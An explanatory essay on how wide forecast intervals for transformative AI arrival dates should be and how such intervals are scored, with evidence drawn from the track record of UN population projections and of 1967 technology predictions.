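# How wide forecast intervals for transformative AI should be, and what past long-range forecasts show

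## What a forecast interval claims and how it is scored

A forecast interval is a range of values with a stated probability that the outcome will fall inside it. Central banks issue such intervals for inflation, and some statistical agencies issue them for population. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) issue them for the date of a milestone, often the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects change civilisation on a large scale. Governments and researchers who plan around these intervals are unprepared for outcomes outside the range if it is too narrow, and have little to plan with if it is too wide.

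The philosopher Toby Ord gave one such range in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years ahead, roughly 2029 to 2126, and he thinks arrival before 2038 is as likely as arrival after it. He gives a 10% chance to arrival before 2029 and another 10% to arrival after 2126 or never, so he expects a one-in-five chance that the range will be wrong. The 10% before 2029 includes arrival very soon. According to Wiblin's account of an interview in August 2026, Ord could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

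The endpoints of such a range are quantiles, values that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding. Ord's 10% quantile is 2029, his 50% quantile, or median, is 2038, and his 90% quantile is 2126. His interval therefore extends 9 years before the median and 88 years after it. This lopsided shape is normal for forecasts of when something will happen, because the event cannot come before today but can come very late.

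When a forecast is lopsided, an "80% interval" can mean different ranges. The usual choice is the central interval, which leaves a 10% probability beyond each end. A forecaster could instead report the shortest range that holds 80% of the probability, which for AI dates would start earlier and end much earlier. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that for most realistic kinds of forecast no scoring formula can reliably reward an honest report of the shortest interval. Such formulas do exist for the central interval, so a forecaster who wants a checkable record should give the 10% and 90% quantiles and label them as such.

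### Fixing the milestone

Two forecasters can publish different intervals because they disagree about the world or because they are forecasting different events. Forethought's essay gives medians from two forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. That is one reading of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The medians are 15 years apart, but they are for different events, so the gap may not come entirely from disagreement about the world.

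The two medians differ partly because the forecasters disagree. But one person could hold both without contradiction, because AI might match top experts years before firms hand over every remote job to it. Ord uses another milestone, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* includes "forecasting very different things while using the same words" among the common mistakes.

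Even people who agree on a definition of AGI may be unable to say which year it arrived. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley but enter so gradually that they cannot say when they did. He notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best AI of the time should already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher but thinks the point is debatable. Anyone scoring an AGI forecast therefore needs a rule, written down beforehand, for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

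### Counting hits

When outcomes are clear, the simplest way to check a set of intervals is to count how many contained the outcome. The share that did is called coverage. Intervals are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often they contain the outcome, so calibrated 80% intervals should have coverage of about 80%.

Even a calibrated forecaster's hit rate can differ from the stated probability by chance. Suppose a forecaster has published 20 intervals at 80%, on unrelated questions, and 12 of them contained the outcome. A calibrated forecaster would expect 16. The number of hits follows the binomial distribution, as in repeated tosses of a weighted coin, so a calibrated forecaster would get 12 or fewer hits only 3.2% of the time. Most people would conclude that the intervals are too narrow.

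The same test often fails to detect overconfidence, though. Suppose a forecaster's "80%" intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, which is serious overconfidence. With 20 questions, that forecaster gets 12 hits or fewer about 58% of the time and 13 or more the other 42%. A calibrated forecaster would get 13 hits or fewer at least 8% of the time, so few people would conclude from a score of 13 or higher that the forecaster is overconfident.

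All this assumes that the questions are unrelated, which is rarely true of long-range forecasts. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, gives the example of the 56 countries of Africa. Births, deaths and migration in neighbouring countries move together, so 56 population totals provide less information than 56 separate tests would. Suppose the 20 intervals fall into five groups of four, and that within each group all four hit or all four miss. Twelve hits then means that three of the five groups hit. A calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer about 26% of the time, so 12 hits out of 20 would no longer be strong evidence of poor calibration.

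Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If the average correlation between the hits on any two questions is ρ, then n questions carry about as much information on coverage as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the grouped example ρ is only about 0.16, and 20 questions shrink to 5. AI timelines are the extreme case. A hundred people who date the arrival of transformative AI are all forecasting one event, and so is one person who revises the date every January for a decade. If they all give the same range, its coverage will be 0% or 100%.

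The order of the misses matters too. Intervals of constant width may contain every outcome in calm years and none in turbulent ones, and still cover 80% of outcomes overall. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most earlier work had tested only the overall rate, and developed a framework for testing whether coverage also holds given what the forecaster knew at the time.

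A more basic weakness is that a forecaster can get the right coverage without knowing anything. Someone who gives an extremely wide range on four questions out of five and an extremely narrow one on the fifth will have coverage close to 80%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed a subtler version by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew the current conditions at random, then drew an outcome scattered around them. One forecaster knew the conditions, and another knew only the long-run spread of outcomes, like someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather from seasonal averages. Both were calibrated, but the second forecaster's 80% intervals work out about 41% wider.

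Another forecaster in the simulation handed each question at random to one of three students. One always guessed too high, one always guessed too low, and one was too unsure. Although each student forecast poorly, their pooled forecasts passed the standard calibration check almost perfectly. This is a reason for caution when a crowd of forecasters is well calibrated as a group.

The informed forecaster differs from the rest in sharpness, which is how narrow the forecasts are. Gneiting and his co-authors propose judging forecasts by their sharpness, subject to calibration. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) gives the same working rule for epidemic forecasts, that intervals should be as narrow as possible while covering roughly their stated share of outcomes.

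### The interval score

The interval score puts width and misses into one number. Take a central interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, and let y be the outcome. The score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l

(u − l) if y lies inside the interval

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

and lower is better. The forecaster pays for every year of width, whatever happens. A miss costs extra, in proportion to its size. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each year by which the outcome falls outside costs 10 points.

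The penalty of 10 points per year missed makes the score proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers moving the upper end one year later. The extra year adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 10 points if the event comes later than that. The move is therefore worth making as long as the chance of a later arrival is above 10%, so the forecaster should stop at the 90% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 10% quantile. Brehmer and Gneiting also showed that, among the standard proper scores for central intervals, this is the only one, apart from rescaling, that treats early and late misses alike and gives the same result if every date shifts by the same number of years.

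Now compare two 80% intervals for the arrival of transformative AI, one from 2027 to 2032 and one from 2027 to 2060.

| Year of arrival | Score of 2027–2032 | Score of 2027–2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 5 | 33 |
| 2034 | 25 | 33 |
| 2036 | 45 | 33 |
| 2045 | 135 | 33 |
| 2070 | 385 | 133 |

If the event comes in 2029, both forecasters' intervals contain it, and the one who said 2027–2032 has the better score by 28 points. If it comes in 2045, that forecaster gets 5 penalty points for the interval's width and 130 for missing by 13 years.

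The better choice of interval depends on the chance of a late arrival. Suppose for simplicity that the event can come only in 2029 or in 2045, and let p be the chance of 2045. The narrow interval has an expected score of 5 + 130p, and the wide one scores 33 either way. The two are equal when p is 28/130, or about 21.5%. If p is higher than that, the wide interval, which runs to 2060, has the better expected score. If the late date is 2060 instead of 2045, the penalty for a miss by the narrow interval is 280 points, and the break-even chance falls to 10%.

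Without the two-date simplification, the wide interval has the better expected score when the average delay past 2032 is more than 2.8 years, counting arrivals before 2032 as no delay and capping each delay at 28 years. A modest chance of a delay of several decades is enough to raise the average above 2.8 years.

A forecaster can do better by stating their own quantiles than by choosing between the narrow and wide intervals. At p = 15%, the narrow interval has a better expected score than the wide one, 24.5 against 33. But a forecaster with those beliefs has a 10% quantile of 2029 and a 90% quantile of 2045, and the interval 2029–2045 scores 16 whichever date turns out right.

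A vague milestone can also make a narrow interval's score ambiguous. If judges cannot agree whether AI passed the threshold in 2031 or 2034, the 2027–2032 interval could score either 5 or 25. The wide interval scores 33 either way.

The score is the same wherever the event lands inside the interval, so a forecaster gets no credit for a good median. Keilman points out that if one person calls a range an 80% interval and another calls the same range a 67% interval, they get the same score when the outcome falls inside it, although the first made the bolder claim. Scores should therefore be compared only between intervals with the same stated probability.

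### Scoring a whole distribution

Many AI forecasters publish a full curve: for every future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The usual score for a curve is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. Write F(x) for the forecast probability that the event has come by date x, and y for the date on which it does come. Then

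CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. For each date, the formula squares the difference between this term and the forecast probability that the event has happened by then, and it adds up the squares over all dates. A perfect forecast would give a probability of 0 for every date before the event and 1 from the event onward.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is measured in years here. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the number of years by which that date was wrong. According to *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017), the score is useful only for comparing one method with another on the same outcomes.

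Keilman works through the trade-off between width and accuracy for bell-shaped forecasts, and his figures convert easily into years. Two forecasters might centre their curves on the same date, one with a standard deviation of 5 years and the other with 20. If the event happens exactly on that date, they score about 1.2 and 4.7 respectively, where lower is better. The narrower forecast's advantage shrinks as the error grows, and the wider forecast scores better once the event is more than about 9 years from the central date.

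The CRPS, like the interval score, is proper. A simulation by the Australian Bureau of Meteorology shows what goes wrong with scores that are not. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated the failure times, in months, of 10,000 products and gave invented forecasters different amounts of information. The forecaster who had the most information and used it correctly had an average CRPS of 0.495. Another with the same information who expected the remaining wait to be half its true length scored 0.576, and one who expected it to be three times its true length scored 1.001. A forecaster who knew only the long-run pattern was perfectly calibrated but came last, at 1.374.

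Then they graded the same forecasts by the probability density each forecaster had placed on the actual outcome, a rule that seems reasonable. The forecaster who expected failures too soon, and was too sure of it, won. The rule is improper because forecasters can improve their score by concentrating probability on the likeliest dates, even when they don't believe in so sharp a peak. AI forecasters could plausibly also be too early and too confident, so an improper score would be a bad way to judge their timelines.

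Proper scores can also rank forecasts differently, chiefly when the outcome is a shock. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the exact outcome, and depends on nothing else. The CRPS takes distance into account. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, compare a broad forecast centred on 60 cases with a sharper one centred on 80, when the true count is 190. The logarithmic score slightly favours the broad forecast because it had a fatter tail. A close approximation to the CRPS favours the sharper one because more of its probability lay nearer to 190. Bracher and colleagues argue that distance matters for decisions such as how many hospital beds to prepare. They think the harsher logarithmic score may be right where a single confident mistake would do great harm. It gives an infinite penalty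 to a forecast that assigned zero probability to the outcome.

The weighted interval score approximates a score for a full probability distribution. It is a weighted average of interval scores at several levels plus the error of the median. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths in the United States, planned to use it with 11 intervals. Someone forecasting transformative AI can therefore publish a handful of quantiles instead of a full distribution, and that is enough for a fair approximation.

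### Scoring an event that has not happened

Every formula so far needs y, the date of the event, and nobody knows that date for transformative AI. An observer in December 2026 can say only that Ord's milestone lies in the future, and the same may be true in 2035. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. Drug trials produce them too, when they end with some patients still alive.

Even before the event, we can sometimes tell which of two forecasts will score better. If 2034 ends without transformative AI, the 2027–2032 interval in the table is certain to score worse than the wide one. It will have missed by at least three years, which gives it a score of at least 35, and each further year adds 10. The wide interval's score stays at 33 until 2060, after which both scores rise at the same rate.

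More often the cut-off comes too soon for that, and the scorer needs a formula that works on unfinished cases, which is easy to get wrong. In *Countdown Regression* (2018), Avati and colleagues proposed one called Survival-CRPS and described it as proper. If the event has not happened by the cut-off, the formula penalizes the forecaster only for probability placed before the cut-off. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the formula is not proper. With a fixed cut-off, the best strategy is to claim that if the event has not happened by then, it is certain to happen immediately afterwards. For example, a forecaster who will be scored at the end of 2030 should say that if transformative AI has not arrived by then, it will arrive on 1 January 2031. If it arrives earlier, the forecaster avoids the penalty for having left probability on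 later dates. If it does not, the formula does not penalize the forecaster for naming 1 January.

The fix is to stop the sum at the cut-off, so that the forecast for later dates cannot affect the score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) builds several such scores, including a version of the CRPS, by censoring the forecast in the same way as the observation before scoring it. Taggart and his co-authors apply this approach to cut-offs at a fixed date. Their examples include a flood model that runs daily and forecasts 168 hours ahead, so on most days the river does not flood within that window, and the model may not have predicted that it would.

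They show that quantiles, and intervals with quantiles as endpoints, can still be scored this way. For the interval score, the scorer replaces any date after the cut-off with the cut-off itself. If the scorer stops at 2040 and the event has not happened, the 2027–2032 interval scores 85, which is 5 for its width plus 80 because the cut-off is eight years past its end. The 2027–2060 interval becomes 2027–2040 and scores 13. If the scorer had stopped at 2030, both intervals would have become 2027–2030 and scored 3. That is correct, because the evidence by 2030 could not have distinguished them.

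Taggart and his co-authors proved that no comparable score exists for a forecast of the mean arrival date, because a small chance of arrival in the year 3000 can move the mean by decades, and no observation made before the cut-off bears on that chance. A forecaster who thinks the event may never happen has no finite mean to report, but can still give a median if the chance of "never" is below one half. If that chance is above 10%, the 80% interval has no last year and should be left open. Kokotajlo's interval runs from 2027 to a finite date after 2050 that Forethought's essay doesn't give. It can also be scored up to a cut-off of 2050.

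Flood forecasters can check their intervals against a new outcome every day, but transformative AI will provide only one. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 2027–2032 and it arrives in 2045. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss 20% of the time, while those of an overconfident forecaster might contain the outcome only 60% of the time and miss 40%, so this miss only doubles the odds that the forecaster is overconfident. A hit would change the odds even less. One outcome cannot establish whether AI forecasters' intervals are the right width, so that evidence has to come from other long-range questions whose answers are already known.

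## How often population forecasts missed their ranges

Population is one of the few things that official bodies have forecast decades ahead for long enough to check the results. The United Nations (UN) issued 24 sets of projections between 1951 and 2015, according to its population director in *Global population projections by the United Nations* (Wilmoth, 2015). A country's population at the end of a period equals its population at the start, plus births and immigrants, minus deaths and emigrants. Forecasters calculate this for each age group, usually in five-year steps, and move the survivors of each group up into the next one. They calculate births from the number of women of childbearing age and an assumed fertility rate (the average number of children per woman). Although the arithmetic is exact, the rates used in it are uncertain. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*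 (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) explains that most of the uncertainty in the projections comes from future birth, death and migration rates.

Population is easier to forecast over long periods than most other quantities because it changes slowly. The World Bank projected in 1998 that about half the people then alive would still be alive in 2050. Most of the women who will have children over the next 25 years are already alive, so an error in forecasting fertility does not compound until the second generation.

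### The world total and its parts

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion for the year 2000. Forty years later its estimate for 2000 was 6.06 billion, so the projection was 3.6% too high. The US National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000) made this comparison for every UN world forecast from 1958 onward and found an average error of 2.8%. The 1968 forecast was the worst, at 7%, and no other missed by more than 4%. *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, by Bulatao, a co-editor of the council's volume, reports an average error of 2.6% across 11 world forecasts since 1957.

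This accuracy took some skill, since assuming constant growth rates would have produced about nine times as much error for the world. But all the UN forecasts the council checked were too high, largely because fertility in several countries fell faster in the 1990s than expected. They were all forecasts of the same number, so they amount to far fewer than 11 independent tests.

Forecasts for single countries were much worse. The National Research Council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000) compared nine sets of country projections by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau with later estimates. The table gives the average size of the errors, ignoring direction. The last column is for a naive forecast that starts from the correct population and assumes each country keeps its growth rate from the previous five years.

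| Years ahead | Error as published | Error with the starting count corrected | Error of the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 9.4% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 25 | 14.2% | 12.6% | 18.9% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% |

Errors grow with the horizon because the error from a wrong growth rate compounds over time and because unforeseen events have more time to occur. Individual errors also varied widely around the averages. At 30 years, one projection in ten was more than 30% too high, and another one in ten was more than 20% too low.

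Why was the world total so much more accurate than the average country? One reason is that a forecast that is too high for Brazil can offset one that is too low for Pakistan. Suppose a total has n equal parts, each with a typical error of s, and that the errors of any two parts have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the total is then

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If every part is wrong in the same direction and to the same degree, the correlation between the errors, ρ, is 1 and none of the error cancels in the total. The National Research Council's *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000) reports a median correlation of 0.08 between the errors for seven world regions in UN forecasts since 1970. With seven equal regions, that correlation would reduce the total's error to 46% of a typical region's. The median correlation in the forecasts of 1950–1965 was 0.29, which would reduce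 it only to 63%.

The average country error was about eight times the world error, a gap too large for cancellation between regions alone to explain. Errors for countries within the same region also offset one another, and migration errors should cancel out in the world total because every emigrant is an immigrant somewhere else. Large countries are also easier to forecast. Twenty-year projections were off by 19% on average for countries with under a million people and by 4% for those with over 100 million, which hold about 60% of the world's population.

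Errors in the components of a projection can also offset each other, making the total more accurate than its parts. When Bulatao added up the errors in each country's starting count, births, deaths and migration, the typical projection was 13% off without offsetting and 7% off with it. Forecasters often underestimated how fast a country's birth and death rates would fall, so they projected too many births and too many deaths. Offsetting helped less with projections of particular age groups, such as schoolchildren or pensioners. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN put the number of children under five 12% too high and the number of people aged 80 and over 12% too low.

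### Wrong at the start, or wrong about the trend

Forecasters often did not know a country's starting population. Correcting that count halves the error in the table at a five-year horizon. Nigeria's 1991 census led the UN to cut its population estimates for the country by almost 30%. The UN even changed its figure for the 1950 world population 17 times in yearbooks published between 1951 and 1996.

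At 30 years the same correction reduces an error of 17.2% by only 1.6 points, so nearly all of the error comes from the trend. The corrected column is the right comparison for the naive forecast, since both start from the right number. At five years the professionals barely beat the naive forecast. Their advantage appears at 20 years and beyond, where knowing how fertility usually declines helps.

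Bulatao separates starting error from trend error differently, counting mistaken estimates of current fertility, mortality and migration as starting error. These estimates can be as wrong as the head count. Errors in them and in the starting population together accounted for more than half of all error in projections of up to 25 years.

Most of the average error came from ordinary misjudgement in countries that had no war or collapse. The council looked for sudden breaks, where a country's annual population growth rate changed by at least 2.5 percentage points from one five-year period to the next. About two dozen countries had one between 1970 and 2000, among them Lebanon, Liberia and Kuwait. Errors for these countries were two to three times as large as for the rest, but excluding them lowers the overall average by only one or two percentage points. A 95% interval still has to allow for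 such breaks, because they produce many of the largest misses.

### Low and high variants

All these figures concern central forecasts. For most of its history the UN expressed uncertainty by also publishing high and low variants, which assume fertility half a child per woman above or below the central projection. Neither variant has a probability attached, but planners naturally read the two as a range.

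The council checked nine rounds of these projections against actual populations from 1965 to 1995. The world total fell between the low and high variants 70% of the time, with about half of the projections for 5 or 10 years ahead and nearly all of those for 15 years or more capturing it. The populations of the seven regions fell within their ranges under 20% of the time at five years ahead, rising to 40% at 20 years or more.

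The ranges did worst at short horizons, even though the forecasts were most accurate there, because the variants differ only in fertility. Ten years into a projection, the low and high variants contain the same number of people over the age of ten and differ only in the number of younger children. Any mistake in the starting count, deaths or migration can therefore push the outcome outside the range.

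Only about 20% of 212 countries had a 2005 population between the low and high variants of the UN's 1995 projections. Errors in growth rates contributed more to the misses than errors in starting counts. To contain 95% of the outcomes, each country's range would have had to run from the central projection divided by some factor to the central projection multiplied by the same factor. That factor was about 1.11 for countries with around a billion people and 1.45 for those with around 100,000. A country with a projected population of 100,000 would therefore have needed a range from about 69,000 to 145,000.

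Those factors come from a single decade, and another decade might have produced different ones. The council based its own 95% intervals on the errors of four UN forecasts made between 1973 and 1994. For China ten years ahead, its interval ran from 3.6% below the central projection to 3.8% above. The factor of 1.11 also comes from past errors, but it gives a range from 10% below to 11% above, nearly three times as wide. Only China and India had around a billion people in 1995, so the factor for that size presumably depends heavily on how errors shrink with population among smaller countries, whereas the council gave most weight to each country's own record.

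The council's intervals also show that the variants were not simply too narrow. The table gives the width of each range as a percentage of the central projection, with medians for 13 large countries and for ten regions.

| Forecast | UN low–high range | 95% interval from past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Large countries, 10 years ahead | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Large countries, 50 years ahead | 31% | 73% |
| Regions, 50 years ahead | 32% | 45% |
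| World, 50 years ahead | 32% | 22% |

The UN's range is about as wide for the world as for a single country, because the high variant assumes high fertility in every country and every future year. In practice, some countries end up above the forecast and others below it, so the range for the world should be narrower. The council had no forecast errors to study beyond 30 years ahead, so it extrapolated its 50-year figures.

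A national agency's projections can span too wide a range, as Norway's do. The official low and high projections for its 2060 population are 5.18 and 7.09 million. *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?* gives an 80% interval of 5.50 to 6.77 million around the same central figure, about a third narrower. Norway's high projection assumes high fertility, long lives and high immigration every year, a combination much less likely than any one of them alone. Without a stated probability, nobody can say whether a low–high range is the right width, and the same range may be far too narrow for one purpose and too wide for another.

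### Ranges with probabilities attached

Since 2015 the UN has published intervals with stated probabilities for its population projections. Adrian Raftery, the University of Washington statistician who led the work, recounts its history in an interview, *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024). A UN official approached him in 2004, partly because he had done similar work for bowhead whales.

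Fertility has begun to fall in almost every country, though in many the decline is far from complete. Where it is complete, fertility fell from a level typically between four and eight children per woman to below about 2.1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Raftery and his colleagues describe this decline with a curve that has five adjustable numbers per country. Most countries provide at most 12 data points, one for each five-year period since 1950, too few to estimate five numbers reliably. The model is therefore hierarchical. It treats each country's curve as a draw from a worldwide distribution of curves, so the estimate for a country with little data is closer to the general pattern. It is also Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows the range as the data allow. A similar model covers life expectancy.

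A computer then draws 2,000 possible futures for fertility and life expectancy in each country and uses the bookkeeping described above to calculate the population each one would produce. The 80% interval covers the middle 80% of these populations. For Egypt in 2100, it ran from 96 to 184 million.

To test the method, Raftery and his colleagues fitted it to data for 1950–1990 and projected the populations of 159 countries for 1990–2010. Keilman reports that close to 80% of outcomes fell inside the 80% intervals and close to 95% fell inside the 95% intervals. The fertility model alone was also well calibrated in tests on the periods since 1980 and since 1995. This record is far better than that of the old variants, but there are reasons to discount it.

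Keilman objects that neighbouring countries are not independent tests, as the previous section explained. The 159 countries also exclude 38 with widespread HIV epidemics, because their mortality follows a different pattern. A forecaster in 1990 could not have known which countries to leave out, though excluding them was reasonable when building a model in 2010. HIV was one of the large surprises of the period, and twenty-year projections of life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa were almost five years too high on average. Raftery also says that his team tried several approaches between 2006 and 2009 before settling on one. Most of the outcomes in the test were already known by then, which may have influenced the choice.

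The intervals also leave out some sources of error. In the version Raftery and his colleagues described in 2014, every simulated future used the same path for migration. The National Research Council had found that migration contributed at least as much as fertility to errors in country projections, and that forecasters had got even the direction of net migration wrong in 38% of cases. In 2015, Wilmoth listed migration, the starting population and current fertility among the uncertainties still to be added.

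### France, the Netherlands and Norway

Keilman scored several population forecasts that were published before the outcomes were known, which is a harder test than replaying the past. The Uncertain Population of Europe project issued 80% intervals for 18 countries, starting from 2003, and based their width on how much fertility, mortality and migration had varied historically. Keilman compared its intervals for three of these countries with what had happened by 2019, and also checked an earlier forecast for Norway and one for the Netherlands.

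In Norway both forecasts were too low from about 2005. After the European Union's eastward enlargement, many more workers came from Poland, the Baltic states and their neighbours than expected. Keilman's scores imply that in 2018 Norway's population was nearly 8% above the centre of the European project's forecast, whose 80% interval extended only about 3% on each side. The scores also imply that the population was about 12% above the centre of the earlier forecast, made from 1996, whose interval extended about 7% on each side.

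The French forecast started from a 2003 population of 59.635 million, the best figure available at the time, which French statisticians later revised to 60.102 million. The error was only 0.8%, but the project treated the starting count as certain, so the intervals for the first few years were very narrow and the outcomes fell outside them. When Keilman shifted the intervals up by the missing 467,000 people, the population fell inside them in many of the years.

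The Dutch population was outside the European project's 80% intervals for a few years, until 2011, and then came back inside them. Statistics Netherlands' 67% intervals were wider, but they also missed for a few years. Keilman doesn't name a single cause, and the records would make it hard to find one. For example, Dutch net migration for 2003–2009 was 214,000 according to the registers but 17,000 after corrections for people who had moved without reporting it.

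Three countries are too few to estimate coverage, but they show that teams trying to measure uncertainty can still omit the cause of the error, which was a political change in Norway and a census revision in France. Forecasters also disagree widely about how much uncertainty there is. The European project's 80% interval for France in 2050, 47 years ahead, is 25.7 million people wide. Keilman compares it with a more recent Bayesian forecast whose 80% interval for 2070, at almost the same horizon, is 6.9 million wide. Both intervals can be calibrated only if France's population has become nearly four times as predictable.

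### South Korea

South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to about 1.2 children per woman by the early 2010s, already among the lowest in the world. Most demographers expected a modest recovery, as had happened in much of Europe, but the rate fell below the low variant of the official projections and reached 0.72 in 2023.

South Korea's fertility of 0.72 children per woman is far below the range the UN's probabilistic model would have given. In the version published in 2014, a country enters a recovery phase once its fertility has risen for two consecutive five-year periods while still below two children per woman. In each later five-year period, the model closes about a tenth of the gap between current fertility and 2.1, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Wilmoth's talk listed South Korea among 38 countries and areas that had entered this phase by 2015. For a country that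 starts at 1.2, the formula gives a central forecast of 1.39 ten years later and a 95% interval from about 1.12 to 1.65. Even a low variant half a child below the central forecast would be 0.89, which is still above 0.72.

Critics had already objected to the long-run level of 2.1 when the UN first used it in 2010, because it made projected fertility rise in many countries. Raftery's team then estimated the level from the data and got a world average of 1.85. That was a better assumption, but it would have lowered the ten-year forecast for South Korea by only about 0.05.

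The larger problem was that Raftery and his colleagues modeled the recovery phase using only countries where fertility had already begun to rise. They estimated the phase's speed and random error from 54 five-year periods in 21 countries, 19 of them European, and left out countries where fertility stayed low or kept falling. The rival forecast *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* raises this objection and names South Korea, Thailand, Canada and Greece as countries missing from the UN's fit. A model fitted only to countries that have recovered will overstate the chance of recovery and make its interval too narrow.

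Wilmoth concluded in 2015 that the variants that add or subtract half a child per woman overstated the uncertainty for some countries with fertility below two. South Korea shows the danger of narrowing a range just because little has changed recently.

### The peak of world population

In its 2024 revision, the UN put the chance that world population will peak this century at about 80%. A decade earlier it was about 30%, and Wilmoth put it at about 23% in August 2015. As late as 2023, *Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková) still projected growth for the rest of the century, with decline only in the 23rd century.

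Raising a forecast from 30% to 80% is weak evidence that the earlier forecast was overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster could do this in up to 37.5% of cases as new evidence arrives. If a forecaster whose 80% forecasts are calibrated did it more often than that, the event would happen more than 30% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.375 is 0.30, and the original 30% would have been too low. For a forecast that starts at Wilmoth's 23%, the limit is about 29% of cases.

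In 2015 the UN's central projection for world population in 2100 was 11.2 billion, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 13.3 billion. By 2024 the central projection had fallen to about 10.2 billion, still well inside that interval. The probability of a peak changed so much because the UN already expected slow growth late in the century, so a modest cut in projected fertility turned slow growth into slow decline.

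Still, the central projection for 2100 fell by a billion, about one standard deviation of the 2015 forecast, in only the first nine of the forecast's 85 years. If forecasters learned about 2100 at an even pace, nine years would typically shift the projection by √(9/85), or about a third of a standard deviation. The actual revision was about three times that, so by this standard the 2015 interval looks too narrow.

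Forecasters may not learn at an even rate, though. If the main unknown is the level at which fertility will settle, a decade of data from China and other large countries could resolve much of it early, and a revision of one standard deviation would be unremarkable. Whether the UN was overconfident depends largely on how evenly that learning happens. There is some reason to suspect overconfidence, because the 2014 version of the model treated the random errors in different countries' fertility as independent. Independent errors mostly cancel in a world total, but a decline that affects many countries together does not. If the 2015 forecast kept that assumption, its world interval was too narrow to allow properly for such a decline.

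The UN's projections for 2050 also suggest that its interval is too narrow. Its central figure rose from 8.9 billion in the 1998 revision to 9.7 billion in 2015, a change of 0.8 billion in 17 years. Yet the UN's 95% interval in 2015 ran from 9.3 to 10.2 billion, which allows for a change of only about half a billion in either direction over the next 35 years. In 2000, the National Research Council used the errors of earlier forecasts to build an interval for 2050 of 7.9 to 10.9 billion, and the UN's 2015 figure falls well inside it.

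## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Population forecasters know that the population they are forecasting will exist, whereas a predicted invention may come decades late or never. Some technology forecasters also avoid this uncertainty because they predict a quantity, such as the cost of solar power in 2019, for something that people already make and sell. Forecasters who give a date for transformative AI are predicting an invention, even when they derive the date from trends in quantities such as computing power.

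People who check old predictions of inventions nearly always mark them right or wrong. That limits what we can learn about interval width, which depends on how many years early or late the inventions came.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 "technical innovations very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002) checked these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*.

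*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts from industry and universities graded every prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had. A 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 "Oops" and a 5 "What?", as in "What were they thinking?". A prediction passed if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% did.

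The best-rated predictions included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the predictions in computers and communication passed, while fewer than about half did in every other field. He attributes the difference to computing and communications equipment, which was already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967 and continued to do so. That is plausible, but he arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, which come from one book.

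The pass mark has some odd effects. If seven judges graded a prediction "Okay" and one graded it "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125 and the prediction would fail. Four grades of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" average exactly 2, so that prediction would pass even though half the judges thought it hadn't happened. In practice, the judges disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had arrived, especially for vague entries such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Muehlhauser doubts that combining the grades better would change the overall picture much.

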